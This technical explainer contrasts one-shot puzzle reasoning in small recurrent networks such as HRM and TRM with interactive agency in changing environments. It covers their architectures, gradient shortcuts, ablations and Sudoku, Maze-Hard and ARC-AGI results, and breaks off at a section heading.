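# One-shot puzzle reasoning and interactive agency in neural models

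## Puzzles with one answer and environments that respond

In one-shot reasoning, a neural model receives the whole problem as one fixed input, such as a Sudoku grid or the map of a maze, and returns one final answer. It may take any number of internal steps, but it gets no outside feedback before answering. (Machine-learning papers also use "one-shot" to mean learning from a single example.) In interactive agency, the model chooses actions that change its later inputs, and uses those inputs and any reward to choose better actions.

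Descriptions of small puzzle-solving networks can easily obscure this difference. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a network of that name (HRM) with only 27 million adjustable numbers, and reports strong results on hard Sudoku puzzles and large mazes after training on about 1,000 examples of each. The paper defines reasoning as "devising and executing complex goal-oriented action sequences", but HRM only devises them. Given a maze, it returns a route drawn on the map without moving through the maze. The same is true of the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a simpler successor. In *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisers of the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks similarly distinguish the first two versions, which test static reasoning, from the third, which tests interactive reasoning.

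### Networks, weights and training

A neural network is a program built from layers of simple units that pass numbers to one another. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, explains that training algorithms, rather than people, adjust the weights when the model makes mistakes. A forward pass carries an input $x$ through the layers to an output $\hat{y}$ without changing the weights, together written $\theta$: $\hat{y} = f(x; \theta)$.

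In supervised learning, every training input comes with its correct answer $y$. A loss function measures how far the network's output $\hat{y}$ is from $y$, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to reduce the loss. For a maze, $y$ can be the same map with the shortest route marked, so the network gets feedback on every square. This feedback requires someone to know the correct answer.

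Large language models mostly reason in text. They produce one token (a word or part of a word) per forward pass and add it to the input for the next, so writing out intermediate steps gives a model more computation from the same layers before it answers. Researchers call this chain of thought. HRM and TRM instead apply the same network repeatedly to a latent state, a set of vectors that the network keeps and updates but doesn't output as text or as an answer. Researchers call this recurrent latent reasoning.

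### The maze as a puzzle

A maze might have two routes from start to goal. The short route takes ten moves and goes through a doorway on the seventh. The long route takes sixteen and avoids the doorway. Nothing in the maze moves, so a model that receives the whole map has all the information it needs to find the right answer before taking a step.

Maze-Hard, one of the tests that Wang and colleagues used, has this form on a larger scale. The map measures 30 by 30 squares, the shortest route takes more than 110 steps, and an answer counts only if it is a valid route of the shortest possible length. The search is demanding, but the map is complete from the start and already implies the answer, so more computation can at least in principle get closer to it.

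### The same maze with a working door

Dang and Rawlinson (2025), in *HRM-Agent*, built mazes whose doors can open or shut after every move, to turn HRM into a model that acts. One design has five doors, each switching independently with probability 0.05 per move. The chance that no door switches during a ten-move walk is only about 8% ($0.95^{50}$).

Suppose the single door is open at the start and the model answers with the short route. The walker reaches the doorway six updates later, when the chance that the door is open is $(1 + 0.9^6)/2$, or about 0.77. So in roughly 23 walks out of 100, the walker finds the door shut, even though the answer was correct when the model gave it.

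Reinforcement learning, the study of learning from reward, has a standard vocabulary for such cases. In the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto (2018) call the decision maker the agent and everything outside it the environment. At time step $t$ the agent receives an observation, which may contain all or only part of the environment's state $S_t$, and selects an action $A_t$. One step later, the agent receives a reward $R_{t+1}$ and the environment enters a new state $S_{t+1}$. An environment step is one action followed by one new observation. An episode is a single run, such as one trip through the maze, after which the environment resets. The agent's policy, written $\pi$, is the rule that maps what it has observed to its next action.

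A reward is a number that measures how well things went without identifying the right action. Sutton and Barto mention a common scheme for mazes that gives −1 for every time step before the escape. Dang and Rawlinson instead gave 1 for reaching the goal, with a small penalty for walking into an obstacle, and discounted later rewards by a factor of 0.95 per step. Under that discount, reaching the goal on the tenth move is worth about 0.63 at the start, and reaching it on the sixteenth is worth about 0.46. Both schemes favour the short route when the door is open.

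A Markov decision process (MDP) combines these pieces. Its core is a function $p(s', r \mid s, a)$, which gives the probability of the next state $s'$ and reward $r$ after the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The process is "Markov" if the current state includes everything from the past that affects the future. In the example, the walker's square and the door's position are enough. If the door ran on a timer, the state would also have to include the timer.

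With full observability, the agent receives the whole state at each step. With partial observability, it receives only part of the state, such as the squares next to it, and must work out or remember the rest. The process is then a partially observable MDP, or POMDP. Full observability does not give the agent foresight, though the two are easily confused. The agent in Dang and Rawlinson's mazes receives the current position of every wall and door, its own square and the goal, but still cannot predict the next switch. Similarly, chess players can see the whole board without knowing the opponent's next move.

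*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) treats training a language model to give one good response per prompt as a "degenerate" MDP with a horizon of a single step. There is one state (the prompt), one action (the response) and one score, and training maximises the expected score $\mathbb{E}[r(a)]$. For an agent, training maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards over the whole episode, $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)]$, where $\gamma$ is the discount. In the single-step case, the response never changes what the model receives next, so the model cannot learn from training how its actions affect later inputs.

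A one-shot reasoner could return a rule instead of a list of moves, such as "take the short route, and if the door shuts, go round". Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested both formats with language models in three simple video games in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*. The model wrote either a sequence of actions or code that chose an action from each new observation. The code helped in Freeway, a road-crossing game with a simple algorithmic solution, but did worse than the action lists in the other two games, where good play was hard to compress into a program. Such a rule is a policy, and whatever executes it interacts with the environment. But the model that wrote it has finished, so if the rule rests on a mistaken idea of how doors behave, the model receives no observations that could correct it.

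### Internal time and environment time

An acting model's internal time counts the updates it makes before an output, while environment time counts actions and their consequences. Dang and Rawlinson call these "recurrent time" and "environment time". In their mazes, the doors stay put while the network runs, so extra updates use no environment time.

More internal updates cannot replace time spent acting in the environment, as the door example shows. Before the first move, the best possible forecast gives the doorway a 0.77 chance of being open on arrival. Even ten thousand further updates would not change that probability, because they all use the same map, though they may well improve the choice between the routes given that probability. After six moves, the model observes whether the doorway is open.

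Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking vs. Doing*, make the same argument about agents that carry out tasks on websites: longer thinking reorganises the information an agent already has, while each further action brings in new information. On WebArena, a test bed of working websites, they had a language model of 12 billion parameters use extra computation either to reason longer before each action or to take further actions after it had declared the task complete. Further actions raised the success rate from 23% to at least 28%, while a similar amount of computation used for conventional methods, such as longer reasoning, gained less than 3%. However, the test set held only 62 tasks, so five points come to about three tasks. The prompt for further actions also told the model to pause and think again, so the gain may not come from acting alone. Reasoning helped too, as writing it out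 before each action had already raised the same model's success rate from about 15% to about 24%.

Those websites, like Dang and Rawlinson's doors, stay the same while the model computes. Many real settings keep changing during that time. Wen and colleagues made their games advance after a fixed number of generated tokens, whether or not the model had chosen an action. As the allowance shrank from 32,000 tokens per step to 4,000, the scores of agents that planned at length fell from 0.92 (out of 1) to 0.05. These agents were carrying out plans made for positions that had since changed. In one game of Snake, the snake moved during the planning, and the outdated plan ran it into a wall. Agents limited to fewer tokens kept pace, but their scores fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games grew harder.

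In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) call this failure the stale state problem and address it by inserting new observations into the model's context while it is still reasoning. On Snake, with 200 tokens between updates, adding this method to training on real-time play raised the reward from 0.56 to 0.94 on the kinds of task used in training. With 100 tokens between updates, the gain was only 0.03, so new observations help little when the model has no time left to process them.

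### What "a single pass" means for HRM

Wang and colleagues write that HRM solves its tasks "in a single forward pass", but what they count as one pass involves much more than one trip through the layers. HRM has a fast module and a slow one. The fast module updates several times for each update of the slow module, and several of these cycles make up one forward pass. A halting mechanism then either ends the computation or starts another forward pass from the latent state the last one produced.

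Each of these blocks is a segment and ends in a trial answer. Deep supervision means training on the trial answer after every segment, not only the last. If a segment has two cycles with two fast updates each, and the model runs 16 segments on a puzzle, it makes 64 fast updates, 32 slow updates, 16 trial answers and one final answer. The count is higher for ARC puzzles because HRM solves 1,000 altered copies of each test input (rotated or recoloured, for instance) and submits the two most frequent results.

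The model receives the same $x$ in every segment and never submits a trial answer, so it gets no feedback from outside. Even so, when Wang and colleagues allowed 16 segments to a model trained with a limit of 8, its accuracy on Sudoku rose. On ARC, extra computation added very little.

The halting mechanism complicates this distinction slightly because it learns by reinforcement. Its state is the latent state at the end of a segment, its actions are "halt" and "continue", and halting earns a reward of 1 if the answer is right. This is a proper MDP, and Sutton and Barto allow for such cases when they write that some actions might be "totally mental or computational". Yet "continue" leads only to another latent state computed from the same map, and the reward depends on an answer key that exists during training. An MDP inside a system is therefore weak evidence of interactive agency, which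 also depends on where the boundary between agent and environment lies. Sutton and Barto's general rule is that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily is outside it. If HRM is the agent, this rule places the door in the maze in the environment and HRM's own trial answers inside the agent.

### Four questions to ask of any system

Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) catalogued 67 deployed systems as agents in *The AI Agent Index*, but noted that the term "agent" has no widely accepted definition. Asking what a given system does is more useful than relying on the label, provided the questions are strict enough.

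Every language model that writes a chain of thought feeds its output back into its own input, so a change of input should count only if it comes through something outside the model. Persistence needs a similar restriction, so carried state means latent state that survives from one environment step to the next. HRM keeps its latent state from segment to segment, but an acting model that does this could still start blank at every environment step. The harness, the software that feeds a model observations and carries out its actions, may also keep written notes for the model, in which case the memory belongs to the combined system.

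Predictions come from a world model, which is an internal or written representation of what the environment will do after an action. A prediction is revised when an observation changes it, so a trial answer that shifts between segments does not count as revision. Nearly every trained model behaves as it does because of some past score or loss, but whether reward still changes anything after training is a separate question.

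| Question | What a yes looks like in the maze with a door | HRM on a fixed map |
|---|---|---|
| Does its output change its next input? | A move puts the walker on a new square, and the next observation shows that square and the door as it now stands. | No. The same map enters every segment. |
| Does its state persist? | Something worked out at one step, such as a planned route, is still available at the next. | Within one puzzle, from segment to segment. There are no environment steps for it to persist across. |
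| Does it revise predictions? | After the door has switched several times, the forecast of when it will switch again changes. | No. It revises trial answers, and no observation prompts the revision. |
| Does reward change its behaviour? | After costly waits at a shut door, the walker turns to the long route sooner. | In training only, through the halting mechanism. No reward arrives when it solves a new puzzle. |

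## How recurrent latent reasoning models solve a puzzle

HRM receives a Sudoku as a sequence of 81 symbols, one for each square, with empty squares given their own symbol. A 30-by-30 maze becomes a sequence of 900. An input network $f_I$ turns each symbol into a vector, $\tilde{x} = f_I(x; \theta_I)$, and these vectors stay the same while the model works on the puzzle.

The fast module $f_L$ and the slow module $f_H$ keep separate latent states, $z_L$ and $z_H$, each with one vector per square. Both modules consist of four Transformer layers, the standard layers of large language models, in which each position can draw information from all the others. With $n$ fast updates per cycle, update $i$ has two parts:

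$$z_L^{i} = f_L(z_L^{i-1}, z_H^{i-1}, \tilde{x}; \theta_L)$$

$$z_H^{i} = \begin{cases} f_H(z_H^{i-1}, z_L^{i}; \theta_H) & \text{if } i \text{ is a multiple of } n \\ z_H^{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The fast module takes the puzzle as input at every update, while the slow module receives it only through $z_L$. At the end of a segment, an output network uses $z_H$ to assign a probability to each possible symbol in each square. The most probable symbol in each square goes into the trial answer. Wang and colleagues ran two cycles per segment, each with two fast updates followed by one slow update.

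Wang and colleagues gave HRM a fast module and a slow module because a network that repeats a single update tends to settle early. Its state approaches a fixed point, where further updates no longer change it. In HRM, each slow update changes the conditions under which the fast module works, so the fast module's state starts moving again, toward a different fixed point. Wang and colleagues call this hierarchical convergence and liken it to brain regions that work at different speeds, though they stress that their comparison with mouse brains is only correlational.

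### Where the 384 layers come from

One segment applies a four-layer module six times, which makes 24 layers. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, calculated the effective depth of a full run as

$$4 \text{ layers} \times (2 + 1) \text{ updates} \times 2 \text{ cycles} \times 16 \text{ segments} = 384.$$

HRM stores only eight layers, four per module, and applies them repeatedly. This lets a small network carry out long chains of dependent steps, such as filling in a Sudoku square that can be solved only after several others. Wang and colleagues found that widening an ordinary Transformer did not improve its Sudoku accuracy, while adding layers helped up to a point.

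The figure of 384 is an upper limit on useful depth. *Latent Reasoning in TRMs is Secretly a Policy Improvement Operator* (Asadulaev, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) reports that looped networks do worse than one-pass networks with the same number of separate layers, so some of the repetitions must contribute little.

If every layer adds to the state, repeated passes also make the state larger until the computation fails. HRM and TRM rescale the state after each addition, a design called post-norm. Wang and Reid (2026) argue in *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* that the recursion needs this rescaling to stay stable. When they replaced most of TRM's attention with Mamba-2, a layer that processes a sequence in order, the recursion still worked, though Sudoku accuracy fell by a few points.

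### Training on the last two updates

Training adjusts each weight using the gradient, which measures how the loss would change if the weight changed slightly. The usual method for computing the gradient in a recurrent network works backwards through every update. This requires storing every intermediate state, so memory use grows with the number of updates.

HRM avoids this with a one-step gradient. It traces back through only the last fast update and the last slow update of a segment, eight layers out of 24, and treats everything earlier as constant. Wang and colleagues justify the shortcut with a result about fixed points. Suppose the state has settled, so that $z^\star = F(z^\star; \tilde{x}, \theta)$, where $F$ stands for one whole update. Differentiating both sides with respect to the weights and collecting terms gives

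$$\frac{\partial z^\star}{\partial \theta} = (I - J)^{-1} \frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta}, \qquad (I - J)^{-1} = I + J + J^2 + \dots$$

The matrix $J$ describes how a small change in the state before an update alters the state after it. The first term, $I$, covers a weight's direct effect in the latest update, and the later terms cover its effects through earlier updates. The formula doesn't use the history of states, so a settled network doesn't need to keep it. HRM keeps only the first term.

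The error from that second simplification is easy to calculate when $J$ is a single number instead of a matrix. If $J = 0.5$, the full sum is 2 and HRM uses 1, so its gradient has the right direction but half the right size. If $J = 0.9$, the full sum is 10, so the gradient is a tenth of the right size. When $J$ is a matrix, the missing terms can also change the gradient's direction.

Deep supervision extends the training across segments. Once the algorithm has adjusted the weights for the trial answer of segment $m$, it hands the latent state to segment $m+1$ as plain numbers, with no gradient attached:

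$$(z^m, \hat{y}^m) = \mathrm{HRM}(z^{m-1}, x; \theta), \qquad L^m = \mathrm{Loss}(\hat{y}^m, y).$$

Training teaches the model to start each segment from whatever state it receives and bring the answer closer to the correct one, which is why the same weights can be used for all 16 segments. It does not account for how one segment's work affects later ones.

### The challenge to the fixed-point argument

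The formula holds only if the state has settled, and Jolicoeur-Martineau doubts that HRM's state ever does. Deep equilibrium models, for which this method was developed, iterate until the state stops changing. HRM instead makes four updates and then applies the shortcut. The first slow update gives the fast module a new resting point, but the fast module then gets only one update before HRM treats it as settled.

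Wang and colleagues support their assumption with a plot in which the updates shrink over time. But the plotted model ran seven cycles of seven updates, while the models in their experiments ran two cycles of two. Even in the longer run, the slow state was still clearly changing at every step.

HRM learns even with an inexact gradient, so this objection concerns the method's justification more than the method itself. Jolicoeur-Martineau also tried the opposite remedy, a version of the smaller model TRM that iterates to a fixed point. It trained more slowly and generalised worse, which suggests that reaching a fixed point is not what makes these networks work.

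### The Tiny Recursive Model as an algorithm

TRM replaces HRM's two modules with a single two-layer network $f$ and gives the two latent states simpler roles. The slow state becomes $y$, the current answer in vector form, and the fast state becomes $z$, a scratchpad for working toward the next answer. Jolicoeur-Martineau supports this interpretation by decoding both states on a Sudoku and finding that only the slow state yields a solution grid.

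With $x$ now standing for the embedded question, TRM runs as follows:

1. Set $y$ and $z$ to fixed starting values.
2. Update the scratchpad six times: $z \leftarrow f(x + y + z)$.
3. Update the answer once: $y \leftarrow f(y + z)$.
4. Go through steps 2 and 3 three times in all. In training, trace gradients through the third time only.
5. Decode $y$ into a trial answer and compute a halting score from it. In training, also compute the loss and adjust the weights.
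6. Hand $y$ and $z$ to the next segment as plain numbers and return to step 2, for up to 16 segments.

The same network can do both jobs because the sum includes the question $x$ in step 2 but not in step 3. A full run calls the network 336 times, for an effective depth of 672 layers.

TRM backpropagates through all seven calls of the third cycle. This takes more memory than HRM's shortcut but doesn't require any assumption about fixed points. The first two cycles only have to improve the state, and deep supervision trains them to do that.

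### What the ablations show

An ablation changes one part of a model and measures the effect. Jolicoeur-Martineau ran a series of ablations on Sudoku-Extreme, a set of very hard puzzles compiled by Wang and colleagues. It has 1,000 puzzles for training and about 423,000 for testing. A grid counts as solved only if every square is right.

| Model | Grids solved |
|---|---|
| HRM | 55.0% |
| TRM | 87.4% |
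| TRM with HRM's one-step gradient | 56.5% |
| TRM with one latent state instead of two | 71.9% |
| TRM with two cycles of two scratchpad updates | 73.7% |
| TRM with attention | 74.7% |
| TRM with seven latent states | 77.6% |
| TRM with four layers and fewer updates | 79.5% |
| TRM without averaging its weights over training | 79.9% |
| TRM with separate fast and slow networks | 82.4% |
| TRM with HRM's halting method | 86.1% |

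TRM's advantage over HRM comes mostly from its gradient. With HRM's gradient shortcut, TRM loses almost all of that advantage, even though it makes as many updates as before. Depth explains much less. With only one cycle of two scratchpad updates per segment, TRM still scored 63.2%, slightly above Jolicoeur-Martineau's best HRM result at any depth (62.3%).

The losses in the table add up to far more than the 32-point gap between HRM and TRM, so the parts depend on one another and no row measures a separate share of the gain. The gap also reflects a change in architecture. HRM uses attention, while TRM's best Sudoku network mixes information between squares with fixed weights, which suits a small grid. The closer comparison is between TRM with attention, at 74.7%, and HRM, at 55.0%.

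Differences of a few points in the table may also reflect when training stopped. In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) trained TRM twice from different random starting points. The best versions saved during training solved 88.4% and 88.1% of the grids, but the final versions solved 70.0% and 84.6%.

Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that recursion helps because a tiny network has little room to memorise 1,000 puzzles, but offers no theory for this.

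### The Maze-Hard results

On Maze-Hard, TRM with attention solved 85.3% of the mazes and HRM 74.5%. The version without attention, which did best on Sudoku, solved none.

This result is less stable than the Sudoku one. When Wang and Reid trained TRM with attention, it ended at 60.8%, and accuracy across their models swung between 6% and 85% during training. Glass and colleagues found a likely cause in the training data. TRM's code produces extra examples by rotating and mirroring each maze along with its marked route. Many mazes have several shortest routes, and the program that made the data picks one by a fixed rule. A rotated route can break that rule, so some training answers contradict the rule used for the test answers.

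In Glass and colleagues' own runs, TRM solved 84.6% of the mazes without the extra examples and 11.7% with the faulty ones. With corrected routes, its best average was 94.5%. Their scoring requires every square to match the stored route, so a different route of equal length would count as wrong. A model trained on Maze-Hard therefore also learns a convention for choosing between routes of equal length.

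### HRM's two Sudoku training sets

HRM scored 55.0% after training on 1,000 puzzles. Wang and colleagues also trained it on Sudoku-Extreme-Full, which has 3,831,994 puzzles. In their abstract, they credit "only 1000 training samples" and claim nearly perfect performance on Sudoku, but in the body of the paper they attribute the near-perfect figure to training on the full set.

An ordinary Transformer of the same size solved none of the test puzzles after training on 1,000 puzzles and 16.9% after training on the full set. HRM beat it in both cases, so its advantage doesn't depend on the amount of data. But the experiments on depth, convergence and halting all used the full set, as did the one that found that extra segments raise HRM's accuracy on Sudoku. They therefore don't show how HRM behaves when trained on only 1,000 puzzles.

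The smaller number counts only the original puzzles. Training reshuffles each Sudoku about 1,000 times in ways that keep it valid, such as swapping digits, so the network learns from up to a million different grids.

### What changed in 2026

TRM always gives the same answer to the same puzzle, so rerunning it cannot correct a wrong answer. In *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model*, Sghaier, Parviz and Jolicoeur-Martineau (2026) tracked its latent state on pencil puzzles and found that failed runs circle within one region of the latent space without settling. Some successful runs do the same for several segments, then jump to another region and reach the right answer.

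One way to help a model that gets stuck, without retraining it, is to run up to 100 copies on each puzzle, add random noise to the latent state at every segment, and submit the answer with the highest halting score. On one puzzle that the standard model had failed, eight of 100 copies found the solution and the other 92 stayed stuck. A majority vote would have returned a wrong answer in that case, but the halting score can pick out a rare correct one.

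On a validation set of pencil puzzles, this selection raised accuracy from 80.0% to 94.6%, close to the 96.0% of puzzles that at least one copy solved. Voting reached 86.2%, and one very long run with the same amount of computation reached only 83.4%. On Sudoku-Extreme, accuracy rose from 87.28% to 98.75%. The halting score comes from the model's own latent state, so even 100 attempts involve no outside feedback.

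Glass and colleagues went back to a single latent state, which had cost TRM 15 points in the original ablation. Their model, STRM, makes one kind of update throughout:

$$s \leftarrow (1 - a) \odot s + a \odot f(\mathrm{norm}(s) + x)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that each component of the state $s$ has its own rate $a$. Components with a rate of 1 hold only the network's latest output, and those with a rate near 1/49 average over dozens of outputs. The answer comes only from the slow half of the components. STRM solved 91.2% of Sudoku-Extreme at the end of training, with as many weights and as much computation per segment as TRM. Without the averaging, it solved 99.3% of the training puzzles but 55.0% of the test puzzles, which shows that it had memorised the training puzzles. TRM's separate answer state probably helps because it also slows the path from the scratchpad to the answer.

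A third group of models brings back the fixed point that TRM dropped, and trains the network to reach it. In *Equilibrium Reasoners*, Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026) aim to make the latent state converge on the right answer from many starting points. They report over 99% accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme when their network runs for the equivalent of 40,000 layers, compared with 2.6% for a network without loops. *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) describes a model that drops the separate fast and slow levels and stops when its state has settled, so harder puzzles get more computation.

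In *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, Es'kin and Smorkalov (2026) rewrite the updates as differential equations and add penalties that push the network toward a stable resting point. They report 93.7% on Sudoku-Extreme with 5 million weights and 85.4% with 0.26 million. Although they present the method as mathematically rigorous, they enforce only the first condition of a full stability test, which would take too much computation to run during training. This condition makes the volume of the region around the resting point shrink, but a state could still drift away along one direction if the region shrinks strongly along the others.

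It is unclear how much of the equilibrium models' performance comes from extra computation. The model from *Fixed-Point Reasoners* has a published score of 94.2%, achieved with longer training and up to 35,000 network calls per puzzle, about 100 times as many as TRM uses. When Glass and colleagues retrained it on the 1,000 puzzles with its original code and a smaller computing budget, its best versions averaged 71.1%. They were testing a competitor to their own model, and they did not retrain the networks of Huang and colleagues or of Es'kin and Smorkalov.

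### Looped language models

The same idea works for text. A looped language model passes its latent state through one block of layers several times before it produces the next token. This gives it more computation per token without generating intermediate text. Wang and Reid trace the design to the Universal Transformer, which Dehghani and colleagues published in 2019. In later work that Asadulaev and colleagues cite, looped Transformers outperformed standard ones while using a tenth of the weights.

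Growth of the latent state is also a problem here. Glass and colleagues note that Parcae, a looped language model from 2026, limits this growth by decaying the old state at each pass. The loops receive no new input while they run.

### Halting as a decision process

To choose between "halt" and "continue", HRM estimates the reward that each will bring. A small output layer, the Q-head, computes both estimates from the slow state at the end of segment $m$:

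$$(\hat{Q}^m_{\text{halt}}, \hat{Q}^m_{\text{continue}}) = \sigma(\theta_Q^\top z_H^m)$$

The function $\sigma$ squeezes each estimate into the range from 0 to 1. The Q-head trains by Q-learning, a method that corrects the estimate for an action using the reward and the estimates one step later. Wang and colleagues set these targets:

$$G^m_{\text{halt}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat{y}^m = y \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad G^m_{\text{continue}} = \max(\hat{Q}^{m+1}_{\text{halt}}, \hat{Q}^{m+1}_{\text{continue}})$$

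Suppose the trial answer after segment 3 is wrong, and after segment 4 the Q-head estimates 0.2 for halting and 0.7 for continuing. The targets for segment 3 are then 0 for halting and 0.7 for continuing. At the segment limit, the target for continuing is $\hat{Q}^{m+1}_{\text{halt}}$ alone. The model usually halts when its estimate for halting is higher than its estimate for continuing, but a random rule occasionally makes it run longer so that it also learns what happens in later segments.

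A correct answer earns a reward of 1 no matter how long the model takes. Once the answer is right and stays right, stopping and continuing are both worth 1, so small errors in the estimates of these values determine when the model stops.

When HRM chooses "continue", the next state is

$$z^{m+1} = \mathrm{HRM}(z^m, x; \theta).$$

The old latent state and the unchanged puzzle fully determine the new latent state when the weights are fixed, and nothing outside the network responds to the choice to continue. "Halt" ends the computation and submits the current trial answer.

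During training, halting also frees a place for a new puzzle. But the model's answer doesn't affect which puzzle comes next, the latent state is reset, and the reward covers only the puzzle just finished. Halting mainly saves training time. According to Jolicoeur-Martineau, HRM spends fewer than two segments on the average Sudoku-Extreme training puzzle. During testing, HRM runs all 16 segments regardless of the Q-head's estimates, so halting decisions don't affect the scores.

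TRM's simpler halting method makes it doubtful that the decision process matters. Jolicoeur-Martineau removed the value of continuing, along with the second pass through the network that HRM needs to estimate it. The remaining classifier learns from the answer key whether the current answer is correct. In training, the model stops when the classifier gives the answer a more than one-half probability of being correct. Accuracy was 87.4% with the classifier and 86.1% with HRM's Q-learning, a difference Jolicoeur-Martineau does not consider significant.

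### Each recursion as policy improvement

Asadulaev and colleagues apply the language of agents to the recursion itself. In their account, the policy is the probability that TRM gives to each symbol in a square, and an action $a$ is one of those symbols. Every recursion then comes with two policies. The reference policy $\hat{\pi}_t$ decodes the answer state before the recursion, and the improved policy $\pi_t^+$ decodes it afterwards:

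$$\hat{\pi}_t = \mathrm{softmax}(f_O(z_H^t)), \qquad \pi_t^+ = \mathrm{softmax}(f_O(z_H^{t+1}))$$

Here $f_O$ is the output network, and softmax turns its scores into probabilities. In reinforcement learning, the advantage of an action is how much better it does than the policy's average, and shifting probability toward actions with a high advantage improves the policy. Asadulaev and colleagues use the change in log-probability as a stand-in:

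$$A_t(a) = \log \pi_t^+(a) - \log \hat{\pi}_t(a)$$

They then blend the two policies with a weight $w$, where $w = 0$ gives the old one and $w = 1$ the new one:

$$\pi_{t,w}(a) \propto \hat{\pi}_t(a)^{1-w} \, \pi_t^+(a)^{w}$$

Differentiating the loss with respect to $w$ shows that more weight on the new policy lowers the loss exactly when the correct symbol $y^*$ gains more than the average symbol does:

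$$A_t(y^*) > \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_{t,w}}[A_t(a)]$$

Suppose only 3 and 7 are still possible in a Sudoku square, and 3 is correct. If one recursion raises the probability of 3 from 0.4 to 0.7, then $A_t(3)$ is about 0.56 and $A_t(7)$ is about −0.69. The average under the old policy is −0.19, so the recursion helped, because $A_t(3)$ is above that average. If the probability of 3 had instead fallen to 0.2, $A_t(3)$ would have been −0.69, below an average of about −0.10, and the recursion would have done harm.

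The condition is a useful test for wasted recursions, but it doesn't show that recursions improve the answer. Any two distributions are related in this way, even if the first is good and the second is bad. Asadulaev and colleagues call the later distribution improved because they assume it behaves like a policy conditioned on success. They acknowledge that whether it does depends on training. Checking the condition also requires the correct answer.

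A training method based on this idea gives each segment its own target. The early targets are copies of the solution with many symbols masked or replaced, and the last is the solution itself. With six short segments, the model makes 18 network calls per puzzle, compared with 336 for TRM. It matched TRM's score of 69% on a puzzle about placing queens on a chessboard and did about as well on ARC-AGI-1. On Sudoku, with as much computation as TRM, it reached a similar final score but learned more slowly. All the targets come from the answer key, so the training is supervised and uses no reward.

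The "actions" here have even less effect than HRM's "continue". TRM's next state follows from

$$z_L^{t+1} = f(x, z_H^t, z_L^t), \qquad z_H^{t+1} = f(z_H^t, z_L^{t+1}),$$

and no symbol $a$ appears in either equation. The network passes on its whole latent state without choosing a 3 or a 7, so the next recursion would be the same whichever symbol one counted as the action. The recursion changes the probabilities of the possible answers, and the puzzle stays as it was.

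## What static puzzle benchmarks show about these models

A static benchmark gives a model a fixed input and compares the model's answer with a stored solution. HRM and TRM are known for their results on four such benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Input | Answer | Correct if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku-Extreme | A 9-by-9 grid with some digits filled in | The full grid, including the digits already there | All 81 squares match the only solution |
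| Maze-Hard | A 30-by-30 map with walls, a start and a goal | The same map with a route marked | The route is the shortest one, usually compared with a single stored route |
| ARC-AGI-1 | A few example pairs of grids, and a new input grid | The output grid for the new input | One of two attempts matches in every square |
| ARC-AGI-2 | The same, with more complex rules | The same | The same |

Sudoku's rules are the same for every grid, so a model can learn them during training, but each ARC-AGI task has its own rule. A task shows two or more example pairs, typically three, in which the same unstated transformation turns an input grid into an output grid. The solver has to work out the transformation and apply it to a new input. Grids can be up to 30 by 30, and each square holds one of ten values. According to *ARC Prize 2025*, the tasks assume only concepts that children acquire by about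 the age of four, such as objects and simple arithmetic. Two people who tried the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks scored 97% and 98%. For ARC-AGI-2, the organisers kept only tasks that at least two members of the public had solved.

All-or-nothing scoring can hide how close a model came to a correct solution. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) trained an ordinary one-pass Transformer on Sudoku-Extreme. It got about 61% of the squares right, including the given digits, but solved no more than two of 500 grids. HRM's published score on Maze-Hard is 74.5%, but when they tested the public version of the model on 1,000 mazes, it drew an unbroken route from start to goal in 92.4% of them. Most of its failures therefore seem to be usable routes that are too long or differ from the stored answer.

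### Verified and self-reported scores on ARC-AGI-2

ARC Prize publishes some ARC-AGI tasks with their answers and holds others back. It uses a semi-private set to verify claims. These tasks are not online, but they have passed through the servers of companies whose models ARC Prize tests, so some leakage is possible.

In December 2025, ARC Prize (2025) listed the best verified ARC-AGI-2 scores to date. Earlier that year, it had put HRM through the same verification process, as described in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*.

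| System | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per task | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro with a harness by the company Poetiq | 54% | $31 | Verified |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 | Verified |
| Gemini 3 Pro alone | 31% | $0.81 | Baseline reported by ARC Prize |
| TRM | 8% | not stated | Developer's own |
| HRM | 2% | $1.68 | Verified |

Poetiq also reports that its harness brought Claude Opus 4.5 to a similar level at about $60 per task, but that is the company's own figure. The table shows scores from late 2025, and newer models have almost certainly passed them. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the interactive version of the benchmark, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

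A harness like Poetiq's has a model repeatedly improve its solution using feedback. On ARC-AGI, the example pairs can provide that feedback, because a correct rule has to reproduce them. The pairs are part of the fixed input, so this is still one-shot reasoning, even when it takes many rounds.

Frontier models may also have been trained on puzzles in this format. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained only arrays of numbers and did not mention ARC or its colours, but the model's reasoning used the correct ARC colour names for the numbers. ARC Prize concludes that the training data probably included a lot of ARC material, but cannot tell how much this raised the scores.

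### Where HRM's ARC score comes from

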